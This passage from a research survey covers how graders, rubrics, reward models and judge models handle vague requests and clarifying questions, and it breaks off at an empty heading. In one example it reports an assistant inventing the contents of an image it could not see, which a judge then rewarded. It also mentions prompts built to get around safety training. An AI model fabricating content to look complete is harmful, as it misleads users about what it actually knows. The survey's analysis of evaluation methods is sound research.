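*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly how context changes a grade. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance. A judge model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person, with almost the same instructions. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the user profiles, some of which described people with several problems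 at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for these highly vulnerable users. They scored 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities.

The researchers tested whether it would be enough for users to supply the important facts themselves. They added up to five facts from the profile to the question, so the models could adapt their replies. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that had not seen the profile. A grader may therefore need more context than the user provides, even when the user provides a good deal. However, the researchers did not check the judge against human experts, and it might mark down almost any advice to someone whose profile lists enough problems, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

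### Which users the default answer suits

If graders see a description of the user but the model doesn't, their ratings can also show which users its default answers suit. Malaviya and colleagues chose twelve attributes, including age, income, culture and expertise, and for each attribute collected up to 1,000 queries where it mattered. GPT-4o answered the queries with no information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer was to different kinds of user.

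The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western users, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. People rated answers to 75 of the queries for the last three attributes, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 is perfect agreement. Malaviya and colleagues accept that they would need stronger correlations to be confident in these findings, and the finding on income is particularly weak.

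Later work mostly supports the cultural part of the finding. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models without information about the user mostly gave American or Western answers to questions that depend on location, without pointing out the ambiguity or asking for clarification. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three open models favoured Anglophone norms by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely, but by at most 11 points when they chose from a list. The models often recognised other norms without producing them, which suggests that the default comes partly from how they tend to write rather than from a lack of knowledge. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found a less consistent pattern, in which metaphors that models wrote without a stated culture were closer to American ones for some topics and to another culture's for others.

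Such defaults are a problem for graders as well as users. A British grader who reads a tax answer based on American rules will notice the mistake, but an American grader may not realise that the answer assumes a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that models ask for the user's location when such a question doesn't specify it, or at least warn that the rules vary. A grader would reward either response only if the grading instructions allowed for users in more than one country.

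### Writing a rubric for each request

A rubric written for one request is another way to fix the standard. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, with criteria that physicians wrote for each. Some carry positive points, up to +10, and others carry negative points, down to −10, for things a reply should not do. A judge model decides which criteria a reply meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for a conversation's score:

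score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

A clarifying question can therefore earn credit if one of the criteria calls for it. *Medmarks* (2026) describes context seeking as one of HealthBench's seven themes. This theme covers whether a model recognises that key information is missing and seeks the most informative context. HealthBench also sorts its criteria into five kinds of behaviour, and clarification comes under one of these, "context awareness".

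HealthBench penalises unnecessary questions too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) quotes a criterion that a reply fails if it asks follow-up questions or even states what further information would help. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is losing oxygen. The assistant's reply scored 0 out of 5 for an early emergency referral and 5 out of 5 for staying relevant and not seeking unnecessary context, for a total of 5/10. Unlike VagueBench's ask rate, this scoring can count both over-asking and under-asking as mistakes, though 5/10 seems too high for a reply that missed an emergency.

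In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed over 60,000 physician judgements of whether a reply meets these criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall and on 30% of those about context seeking, the highest rate of any theme. Missing information in the conversations seems to explain part of the disagreement.

| What was uncertain in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
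|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

This is probably the best evidence for adding context before grading. Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain, but about twice as often when somebody could have supplied the missing facts. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement remains unpredictable from case to case. Still, if missing information caused the whole difference, supplying it would cut disagreement across these cases from about 19% to 13%. The real gain might be smaller, since vague conversations may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

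The physicians' choices can also be challenged. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines can establish which treatment to recommend but are less likely to show how many questions a worried person will tolerate.

### Rubrics since HealthBench

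OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It tests consultations, documentation and medical research, as Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that physicians again write a rubric for each case and that the scoring adjusts for length.

The new benchmark seems to reward replies that combine an answer with a question. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a medical model, describes a prompt instructing models to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and, where possible, give useful guidance under explicit assumptions. All four models tested scored higher with this prompt, before and after the adjustment for length. The prompt also included an instruction to check the request for mistaken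 premises, which may account for some of the gain.

Other medical rubrics grade the questions a model asks. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) covers multi-turn consultations and sorts the questions a doctor would ask into groups, such as the character of the symptoms, the patient's history and the signs that would rule out a dangerous alternative. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates essential requests for information from useful but optional ones. A model that misses an essential question scores at most 2 out of 5 on this part, and the guidance favours models that avoid unnecessary questions. A model gets credit for a good question even if the patient can't answer it.

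That distinction would improve AskBench's rubrics. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the rubric for a sick child includes exact age, vital signs, gestational age at birth, geographic origin and detailed dietary history. A doctor might need only one or two of these to decide what to do first.

Rubrics written by physicians are expensive, and model-written rubrics are not yet a dependable substitute. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies and had experts write a rubric for each request without seeing the replies. The experts could include unstated needs, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Judge models picked the better reply about 27 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with model-written ones. The researchers deliberately chose pairs that expose superficial grading, so the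 gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

In *RubricRAG* (2026), models writing rubrics without examples likewise missed many of the detailed clinical criteria that people had included, though examples from similar cases helped. Results were better in finance, where the system in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) used expert guidance to write rubrics that produced scores close to those from experts' own rubrics. A financial question often has figures that any expert would expect to see, whereas someone writing a rubric for "Is coffee good for you?" first has to guess about the reader.

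### Whether invented users resemble real ones

In Malaviya and colleagues' checks, people found most of the answer sets realistic, meaning that somebody could plausibly give those answers. The checks didn't measure how often real users would give them. A query about Switzerland might come mostly from people on a tight budget, for example, but the method can't detect that.

Research on simulated people gives reasons to be cautious about context that a model invents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real survey answers with answers from four models playing people of different backgrounds. Identity predicted attitudes much more strongly in the models' answers than in the real ones. A model that invents a context might similarly give an elderly user the preferences it associates with old age. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adds that one person's behaviour varies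 more across situations than people vary from one another. If so, a profile of fixed traits may leave out what matters most, such as whether the person is asking about coffee out of curiosity or because of chest pains.

The problem is larger when the invented user also has to talk. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones, gave their information earlier and rated the service more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation*, a similar comparison across four countries, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Graders who hope to correct a bias towards Western users could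 therefore reintroduce some of it through the users they invent.

Sometimes the missing context doesn't have to be invented, because many vague messages come in the middle of a conversation and the earlier messages show what the user meant. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), removing those earlier messages materially changed the answer in 44.7% of cases. An evaluator who has them should show them to both the model and the grader. An evaluator can also shorten a request and grade the replies against the full original, as *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* does. The context is then real, although the users may not be typical, as with VagueBench.

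### One user standing for many

Even a realistic user is only one of the people who might have sent the request. Nine follow-up questions with four possible answers each allow 262,144 combinations of answers, and Malaviya and colleagues' comparisons use one combination per query. That may be enough to compare two models over 1,881 queries, since the effects of which combinations were picked tend to average out. But one combination is a poor basis for judging a single reply, because an assistant could lose marks for failing to guess a fact it had no way of knowing.

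A fairer grade would average over the users who might have asked. Let w be the share of askers who are of a given kind, and g the grade that the reply deserves from them:

average grade = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Suppose a general reply about coffee deserves 5 out of 5 from healthy people but 2 from people with high blood pressure, and a reply covering both groups deserves 4 from each. If a quarter of users have high blood pressure, the general reply averages 4.25, higher than the fuller reply's 4. If the grader counts both groups equally, the general reply averages 3.5 and ranks lower. So with added context, the grader still needs to know how common each kind of user is, as an assistant does when it decides whether to guess.

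### Whether more agreement means better grading

In Malaviya and colleagues' study, people who graded with context had to mark whether each reply satisfied each of the user's answers before choosing one. Comparing two columns of ticks is easier than judging two essays, so this extra step might have raised agreement even if the listed needs had been unimportant. When one reply met more needs than the other, agreement among people was 77% to 83%. Malaviya and colleagues report this as a gain of 9 to 15 points, but their baseline figures match those for the judge models. Against people's own baseline, the gain is 11 to 13 points.

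Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria bring judge models closer to people. They had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench and a set of everyday conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim suggest that a rewrite can lead every judge to read an unclear criterion the same way, even if the human graders read it differently. Adding details about an invented user to a vague request could have the same effect.

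Adding context to the request can still make judge models more accurate, but it doesn't always. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that explaining the user's request consistently improved safety judgements on one set of prompts and had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant context made little difference to most judges, so the improvement probably came from the information rather than the longer prompt. Malaviya and colleagues had no control with irrelevant context. Giving some graders a checklist for the wrong user would show how much of the extra agreement comes from information about the actual user.

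## What annotators' disagreement does to reward models and judge models

Most comparisons that developers train on come without added context. Annotators see a request and two replies, imagine who might have sent the request, and pick a reply for that person. If they imagine different people, they pick different replies, and whoever trains the reward model has to turn the split vote into a score.

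### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose publishers had released only pooled ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a reply or declaring a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference.

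A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Annotators were sharply divided on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, meaning that each reply was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into four groups: underspecified requests, style, refusals and errors. Style was the largest group, and disagreement about length, just one part of it, appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Underspecified requests appeared in 20% and 22%. For example, a user who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning the database program, could have wanted either of the two replies. One was a first-person introduction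 as a robust and scalable server, and the other was the command prompt a real server would show.

These figures imply that about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs split at least partly because of a vague request. That probably understates the problem, because a pair enters this category only if the two replies reflect different readings of the request. When both models default to the same reading, the vague request goes uncounted. The researchers also count technical level as style. But whether an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should mention the Copenhagen interpretation depends on who is asking, and Malaviya and colleagues would call that missing context.

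Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want rather than from mistakes, but mistakes could also explain many of them. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If annotators comparing two replies were equally inconsistent, and everyone really agreed on the better one, each would pick the wrong reply about 15% of the time. Four of them would then fail to agree unanimously on 47% of pairs, which is more than the 39% in MultiPref. This calculation shows that counting disagreements can't rule out noise, though it doesn't show that they are noise, because the four tasks may have been harder than comparing two replies. Reading the disagreements doesn't entirely rule out noise either, because when two replies differ in length, a reader can usually explain a disagreement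 by length, even one caused by a mistake. Asking the same annotators to compare the replies again after a few weeks would be a better test.

Developers can't solve this by dismissing a few careless people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently annotators rated harmful content and found a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad annotators.

### From a split vote to a score

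The Bradley–Terry model turns A's lead over B into a probability P that A wins. Solving its formula for the lead gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. If the developer trains on every label, the model's average loss on this pair is

loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

This is lowest at P = 0.6, so the best lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 99 of the 100 annotators had preferred A, the lead would have been about 4.6, so a small lead correctly reflects a close vote.

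But developers usually take a majority vote first, and the pair then enters the training data as a plain win for A. The loss becomes −ln P, which keeps falling as P approaches 1, so widening A's lead always reduces it. In practice, the lead stays finite because training stops and other pairs pull the scores in other directions. But the label is the same as it would be after a unanimous vote, so the model can't learn from it that this vote was closer. A majority vote leaves only one interpretation in the data, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the way developers pool valid disagreement determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

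Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the pooled 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. On average, it scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when the annotators agreed, 1.22 points apart on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the sharply divided ones. When most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. The model therefore scored sharply divided pairs more like pairs the annotators agreed on than like ties.

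Training on every label made the models generally less confident. On MultiPref, the predicted probability that the better reply would win an agreed pair fell from 79% to 67%, and the figure for ties fell from 66% to 58%. But the researchers found that the models still didn't distinguish split pairs from agreed ones. A single score for each reply isn't suited to that task, because a small difference between two scores can mean either that everybody finds the replies about equally good or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other.

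### How the most valuable reply can lose

Even if a developer keeps every label instead of pooling them, comparisons can rank a clarifying question below a guess that is worth much less on average. In an invented example, 60% of the people who send a request mean reading A and 40% mean reading B. Each person values the right answer at 1, a clarifying question at 0.9 and the wrong answer at 0.

| Reply | Value to people who mean A (60%) | Value to people who mean B (40%) | Average value |
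|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clarifying question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The clarifying question has by far the highest average value. But everyone who means A slightly prefers answer A to the question, so answer A wins 60% of the comparisons. The labels record how many people preferred each reply, but not how much each person would lose by getting the other one. The 60% would lose 0.1 each if the assistant asked, while the other 40% would lose 0.9 each if it guessed A.

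The result also conflicts with the rule that an assistant should ask when the expected benefit exceeds the burden of asking. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the rule favours asking until the assistant is 90% sure of the reading. Comparisons between the question and the most likely answer favour the answer once the probability of that reading passes 50%. Between 50% and 90%, a developer who trains on these labels therefore rewards guessing where the rule favours asking.

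In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or how they interpreted the request. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others.

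In the example, answer A beats each of the other two replies 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The clarifying question beats answer B 60% of the time and answer A 40% of the time, so its count is 0.5. Answer B's count is 0.4. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score answer A about 0.27 points above the question, and the question about 0.27 points above answer B. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to guess A.

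The researchers give the example of American students who ask a chatbot for advice on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Leaving it out saves them a moment of reading, but it could hide the information that makes college affordable for a low-income student. The Borda count gives the small inconvenience as much weight per person as the large loss.

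Hidden context doesn't always do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every reply, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Tiredness or distraction among annotators might roughly meet that condition, but a vague request doesn't, because the user's meaning greatly affects the value of a direct answer and barely affects the value of a question.

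Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Suppose everybody in the example values the question at 0.1 rather than 0.9. People who mean A still rank answer A first, the question second and answer B last, and people who mean B still rank them in reverse. The comparisons are the same as before, but the question now has the lowest average value of the three replies. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons with hidden context aren't always enough to identify which reply has the highest average value.

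The ranking also depends on which other replies are in the data. The table gives the Borda counts when a developer adds a fourth reply to the example, either a general reply worth 0.5 to everybody or a multi-reading answer worth 0.95 to everybody.

| Replies in the data | Answer A | Question | Answer B | Added reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| With a general reply | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
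| With a multi-reading answer | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The clarifying question ranks first when the data include a mediocre general reply, because everyone prefers the question to that reply. If the data instead include a good answer that covers several readings, the question ranks last, below even an answer that is wrong for 60% of users. The question is still worth 0.9 on average, but every user likes some other reply slightly better. Whether comparisons work against questions in practice therefore depends on which replies a developer happens to sample.

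Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the original example, people who mean B would do better by claiming to prefer the question to answer B, because the question's count would rise to 0.7 and the assistant would ask instead of guessing A. Paid annotators rarely have a motive to do this, but users who rate replies in a live product might.

In theory, numerical ratings avoid the basic problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns each reply's average value, which is 0.9 for the clarifying question in the example. This works only if annotators use the scale in the same way and can predict how useful the answer that follows the question will be.

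### Reward models that record disagreement

A reward model can also predict a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. The simplest kind predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much the reply's value varies between people. The probability that A beats B is then

P = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example above, answer A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, while the question has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0. A developer could tell the assistant to avoid replies with a wide spread, which would favour the question.

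Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward models which standard applied to which pair. In the mean-and-variance model, the text of the replies could explain 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for both together. This drop indicated that the model was missing information that affected the judgements. The researchers also tested how often the models scored harmful replies higher on prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. A model that predicted a full distribution did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their average, but 13% when it ranked them by the low end of the range. They didn't test vague requests, but ranking by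 the low end should also favour replies that suit most readings of a request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the training so that the model also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. They measured how often several reward models picked the reply that annotators preferred, and used AUROC to measure how well the models detected pairs of replies that annotators disagreed on. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random pair with disagreement as more divisive than a random pair with agreement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

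| Reward model | Picks the preferred reply (MultiPref) | Detects splits (MultiPref) | Picks the preferred reply (HelpSteer2) | Detects splits (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 training | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
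| Predicts how many annotators give each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The ordinary models score slightly below 0.5, so if anything they rated the two replies further apart when annotators disagreed. The new mean-and-variance model picks the preferred reply as often as the ordinary models do and detects some of the disagreement, but its score of 0.65 is modest. If its ratings follow bell curves, a developer who set it to flag half of the pairs annotators disagreed on would also flag about 30% of the pairs they agreed on.

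The method also can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations from comparisons alone, because doubling all of them leaves P unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with such ambiguity by adding coarse labels for individual replies, such as good, normal or bad. Estimating the variance doesn't get around the impossibility proof either, because a question worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1 still produce identical comparisons.

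The scores for a reply that is right for 60% of people and useless to the rest have two peaks, which a mean and a variance don't show. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form separate clusters. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often on HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators disagreed more.

Most methods for learning from disagreement focus on the annotators rather than the request. Xu and Jurgens found few that treat ambiguity in the text or the task as a cause. Learning each annotator's habits would help with disagreement about length, since someone who likes short replies probably likes them most of the time. It would help less with the PostgreSQL request, because the same annotator might imagine a different user next time.

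### Judge models on split pairs

Judge models are no better than reward models at recognising when annotators are closely split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a judge model the instructions used for Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Annotators' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
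| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged sharply | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on sharply divided pairs as on agreed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call the divided pairs ties. That seems too strict if three of four annotators preferred the same reply, since a judge that picks that reply has correctly predicted the majority's choice. But the verdict doesn't show that a quarter of the annotators preferred the other reply.

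*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that much of judge models' apparent advantage over human annotators comes from the way researchers compare them. In some earlier comparisons, judges agreed better with the pooled human label than people agreed with one another. This seemed to support letting judges overrule people on disputed pairs, on the grounds that judges are more accurate. The paper reanalysed ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain a change.

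The usual comparison between judge models and human annotators favours the judge in two ways. Researchers compare the judge with the median of several ratings, which is steadier than any single rating, but they compare people with other individuals. They also use the human ratings, but not the judge's, to select the disputed items, so those people are bound to agree poorly on them. He et al. therefore put a person in the judge's place and kept that person's ratings out of the selection. On disputed code summaries, this reproduced GPT-4 Turbo's apparent advantage in judging content. With a fair baseline, the best judge in each of the original studies did worse than a person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

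Judges also disagree with one another on ambiguous items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge set-ups that classified answers as right or wrong. They were 96.5% accurate on average, but two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change many verdicts on vague requests while barely changing overall accuracy.

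Judges may do better if they can say they are unsure. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer questions about court opinions with "hard to say", and they chose it more often on questions that divided the human annotators. So models can pick up some of the signs that people will disagree. But Arena-Hard's judge could also have called a tie, so a neutral option isn't always enough. An option such as "it depends on who is asking" would fit a vague request better than a tie, since one reply may be much better than the other for any particular user.

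### Whether judges mark clarifying questions down

A judge that has to choose may favor answers that cover several readings of a request over clarifying questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with underspecified requests from CocoNot, a collection of prompts that a model shouldn't simply comply with. GPT-4o sorted the replies of three models into these two types, and a judge model scored each reply out of 10. The answers covering several readings averaged 8.48 and the clarifying questions 6.94.

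The researchers consider both responses equally valid and take the gap as evidence of bias, but it may have other explanations. GPT-4o's instructions defined the second category as a refusal in which the model can't fully carry out the request and asks for clarification, so the lower score may partly be a penalty for sounding unhelpful. The two averages also come from different replies, and the requests that led models to ask may have been harder to answer well. Finally, an answer that covers several readings sometimes deserves the higher score. If there are only two readings and each takes a sentence to answer, reading both answers is less work for the user than replying to a question.

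The second piece of evidence comes from WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge model grades answers to real users' requests. The researchers used their best detector of disagreement to rank the requests and read the 50 most divisive. Eight of these were underspecified, and in six of the eight at least one model had asked for clarification instead of answering. The clarifying question lost in five of the six. The sample is tiny, and five or more losses would happen about 11% of the time if each result were a coin toss.

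The individual cases are more informative than the count, though they support different conclusions. In one, the user wanted three natural Spanish translations of an obscure and sexually suggestive English phrase. GPT-4 Turbo noted that the phrase was ambiguous, offered three translations for different contexts and scored 8. Gemini 1.5 warned that a translation might be offensive, asked what the phrase meant and scored 2. The judge may have penalized the warning more than the question, and GPT-4 Turbo's reply was arguably better.

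The judge's scores are harder to defend in another case. A user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral. The judge gave this reply a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and stated an integral, which it had presumably made up. The judge gave that reply an 8. The researchers class this as a disagreement about a refusal, not about a vague request, but it shows the danger of a judge favoring a reply that looks complete when only the user can supply the missing information.

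More recent evidence suggests that judges don't always mark questions down. *CLAIM* (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions and had GPT-5 compare its replies with those of other models on 100 requests. GPT-5 preferred the trained model to most of the others, and so did human graders. Ties were more common against the strongest competitors, which often also asked a reasonable question. Some of the comparisons were therefore between two questions and don't show how GPT-5 would rank a question against a good direct answer.

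A judge's instructions can also reverse its verdict. *TIPS* (2026) tells its judge to accept a reply that asks for clarification or declines to answer an underspecified question, and to reject a direct answer that ignores the problem. For example, "The capital is Paris" is an unacceptable reply to "What's the capital". A judge told only to weigh helpfulness and accuracy could easily prefer that reply to a clarifying question. Models may need the explicit instruction. Su and Cardie found that they often recognise ambiguity when asked about it but ignore it when answering, and a judge could do the same when grading.

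### Whose preferences the labels record

A developer also influences the labels by choosing whom to hire. In MultiPref, two of the four annotators for each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

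Chance could explain part of this. If annotators picked the wrong reply 15% of the time, as in the calculation above, the two groups would prefer opposite replies on about 6% of the pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other. But experts and crowdworkers probably also imagine different users. A cardiologist grading a reply about coffee is more likely than a student to think of a patient with high blood pressure.

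The difference between experts' and crowdworkers' labels hardly matters for some purposes. Both sets of labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because disagreements in both directions largely cancelled out. Jha warns that this depends on the number of models. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance that at least one would change places is about 86%. The disagreements are more likely to affect a reward model, since it learns from individual pairs, although Jha did not test one.

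The three judge models that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A judge's reported rate of agreement with people, such as 80%, therefore depends partly on which people were chosen. However, the order of the replies mattered more than the choice of annotators. Swapping the order reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

Outsiders can rarely check who supplied the labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the developers of major models almost entirely stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. It recommends that they publish each annotator's labels separately, which would also let researchers see how close each vote was.

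### Removing the requests that divide people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose that makers of general benchmarks with a judge model use their detector to find requests that divide annotators, then examine and remove them. They want to be fair to models with a consistent policy. A model that always asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, or always refuses when some people would consider an answer unsafe, loses points on such requests because the judge happens to favour a different policy.

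Developers already remove disputed pairs from training data. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 26 million preference pairs from public sources. They had annotators start with objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair an annotator couldn't decide. One reason they give is that in some conversations the user's question was vague and both replies asked for clarification in slightly different words.

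Discarding such a pair loses little, since it can't show whether asking was better than answering. But Liu and colleagues also filtered pairs automatically. They trained a reward model on labels verified by fewer than 20 annotators and dropped pairs whose labels conflicted with it. In an experimental version, they swapped the labels on some of the dropped pairs and put them back. Swapping labels makes sense when the wrong answer to a mathematical problem was marked as better, and about three quarters of their pairs were objective. For a vague request, it could turn the vote of somebody who meant reading B into another vote for reading A.

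Their practical case for filtering is strong. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text format. Their best 8-billion-parameter model beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. But they also note that the pairs in several of these benchmarks have a strong preference signal. Good scores on such clear pairs can't show whether a reward model has become worse at handling vague requests.

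How much is lost by removing divisive requests depends on what the remaining data is for. Leaving out the PostgreSQL request matters little in a benchmark that compares models' knowledge or coding, but much more in one that is supposed to represent what people ask, because real users send such requests and the assistant has to respond somehow. The divisive requests are the most important ones for deciding when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. Removing them would stop judges from penalising a model that asks, but it would also hide the mistakes of a model that always guesses.

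Relying on the detector makes removing requests riskier, because at a score of 0.65 it would miss many divisive requests and flag many ordinary ones. It does better at the extreme end of its ranking. Of the 50 WildBench requests it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to refuse and eight were underspecified. That is good enough for choosing requests for a person to read, but not for deleting them automatically.

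Evaluators can keep the divisive requests and change how they score them. He and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates how strong the preference is in each comparison and how likely the pair is to be a tie or ambiguous. An evaluator could use the second estimate to give a disputed verdict less weight. With either method, the grader still doesn't know what the user meant, so if an evaluator can find that out, adding it to the request is better than any way of averaging the guesses.

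## Whether preference labels teach models not to ask

A clarifying question is hard to judge before the user has replied to it. An annotator who compares one with a direct answer can see that the question leaves the request unanswered and gives the user more to write, but can't see the answer that would have followed. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this is why assistants so often guess what a user means. On their account, models learn to answer rather than ask because developers train them on large numbers of single-turn labels, which annotators give after seeing only the assistant's next message.

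Preference labels could plausibly teach models not to ask, but this depends on what annotators assume about the rest of the conversation, which they can't see. Suppose a right answer scores 1, asking a question first subtracts 0.1, and the assistant would answer correctly nine times in ten once the user had replied. Asking then has an expected score of 0.8. An annotator who expects only seven correct answers in ten would put it at 0.6, and would wrongly prefer a direct answer with an expected score of 0.7. But Laban and colleagues found that models often make poor use of what users tell them later in a conversation, and an annotator who doesn't know this would overrate questions. Single-turn labels could therefore teach models to ask either too little or too much.

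### What developers tell annotators

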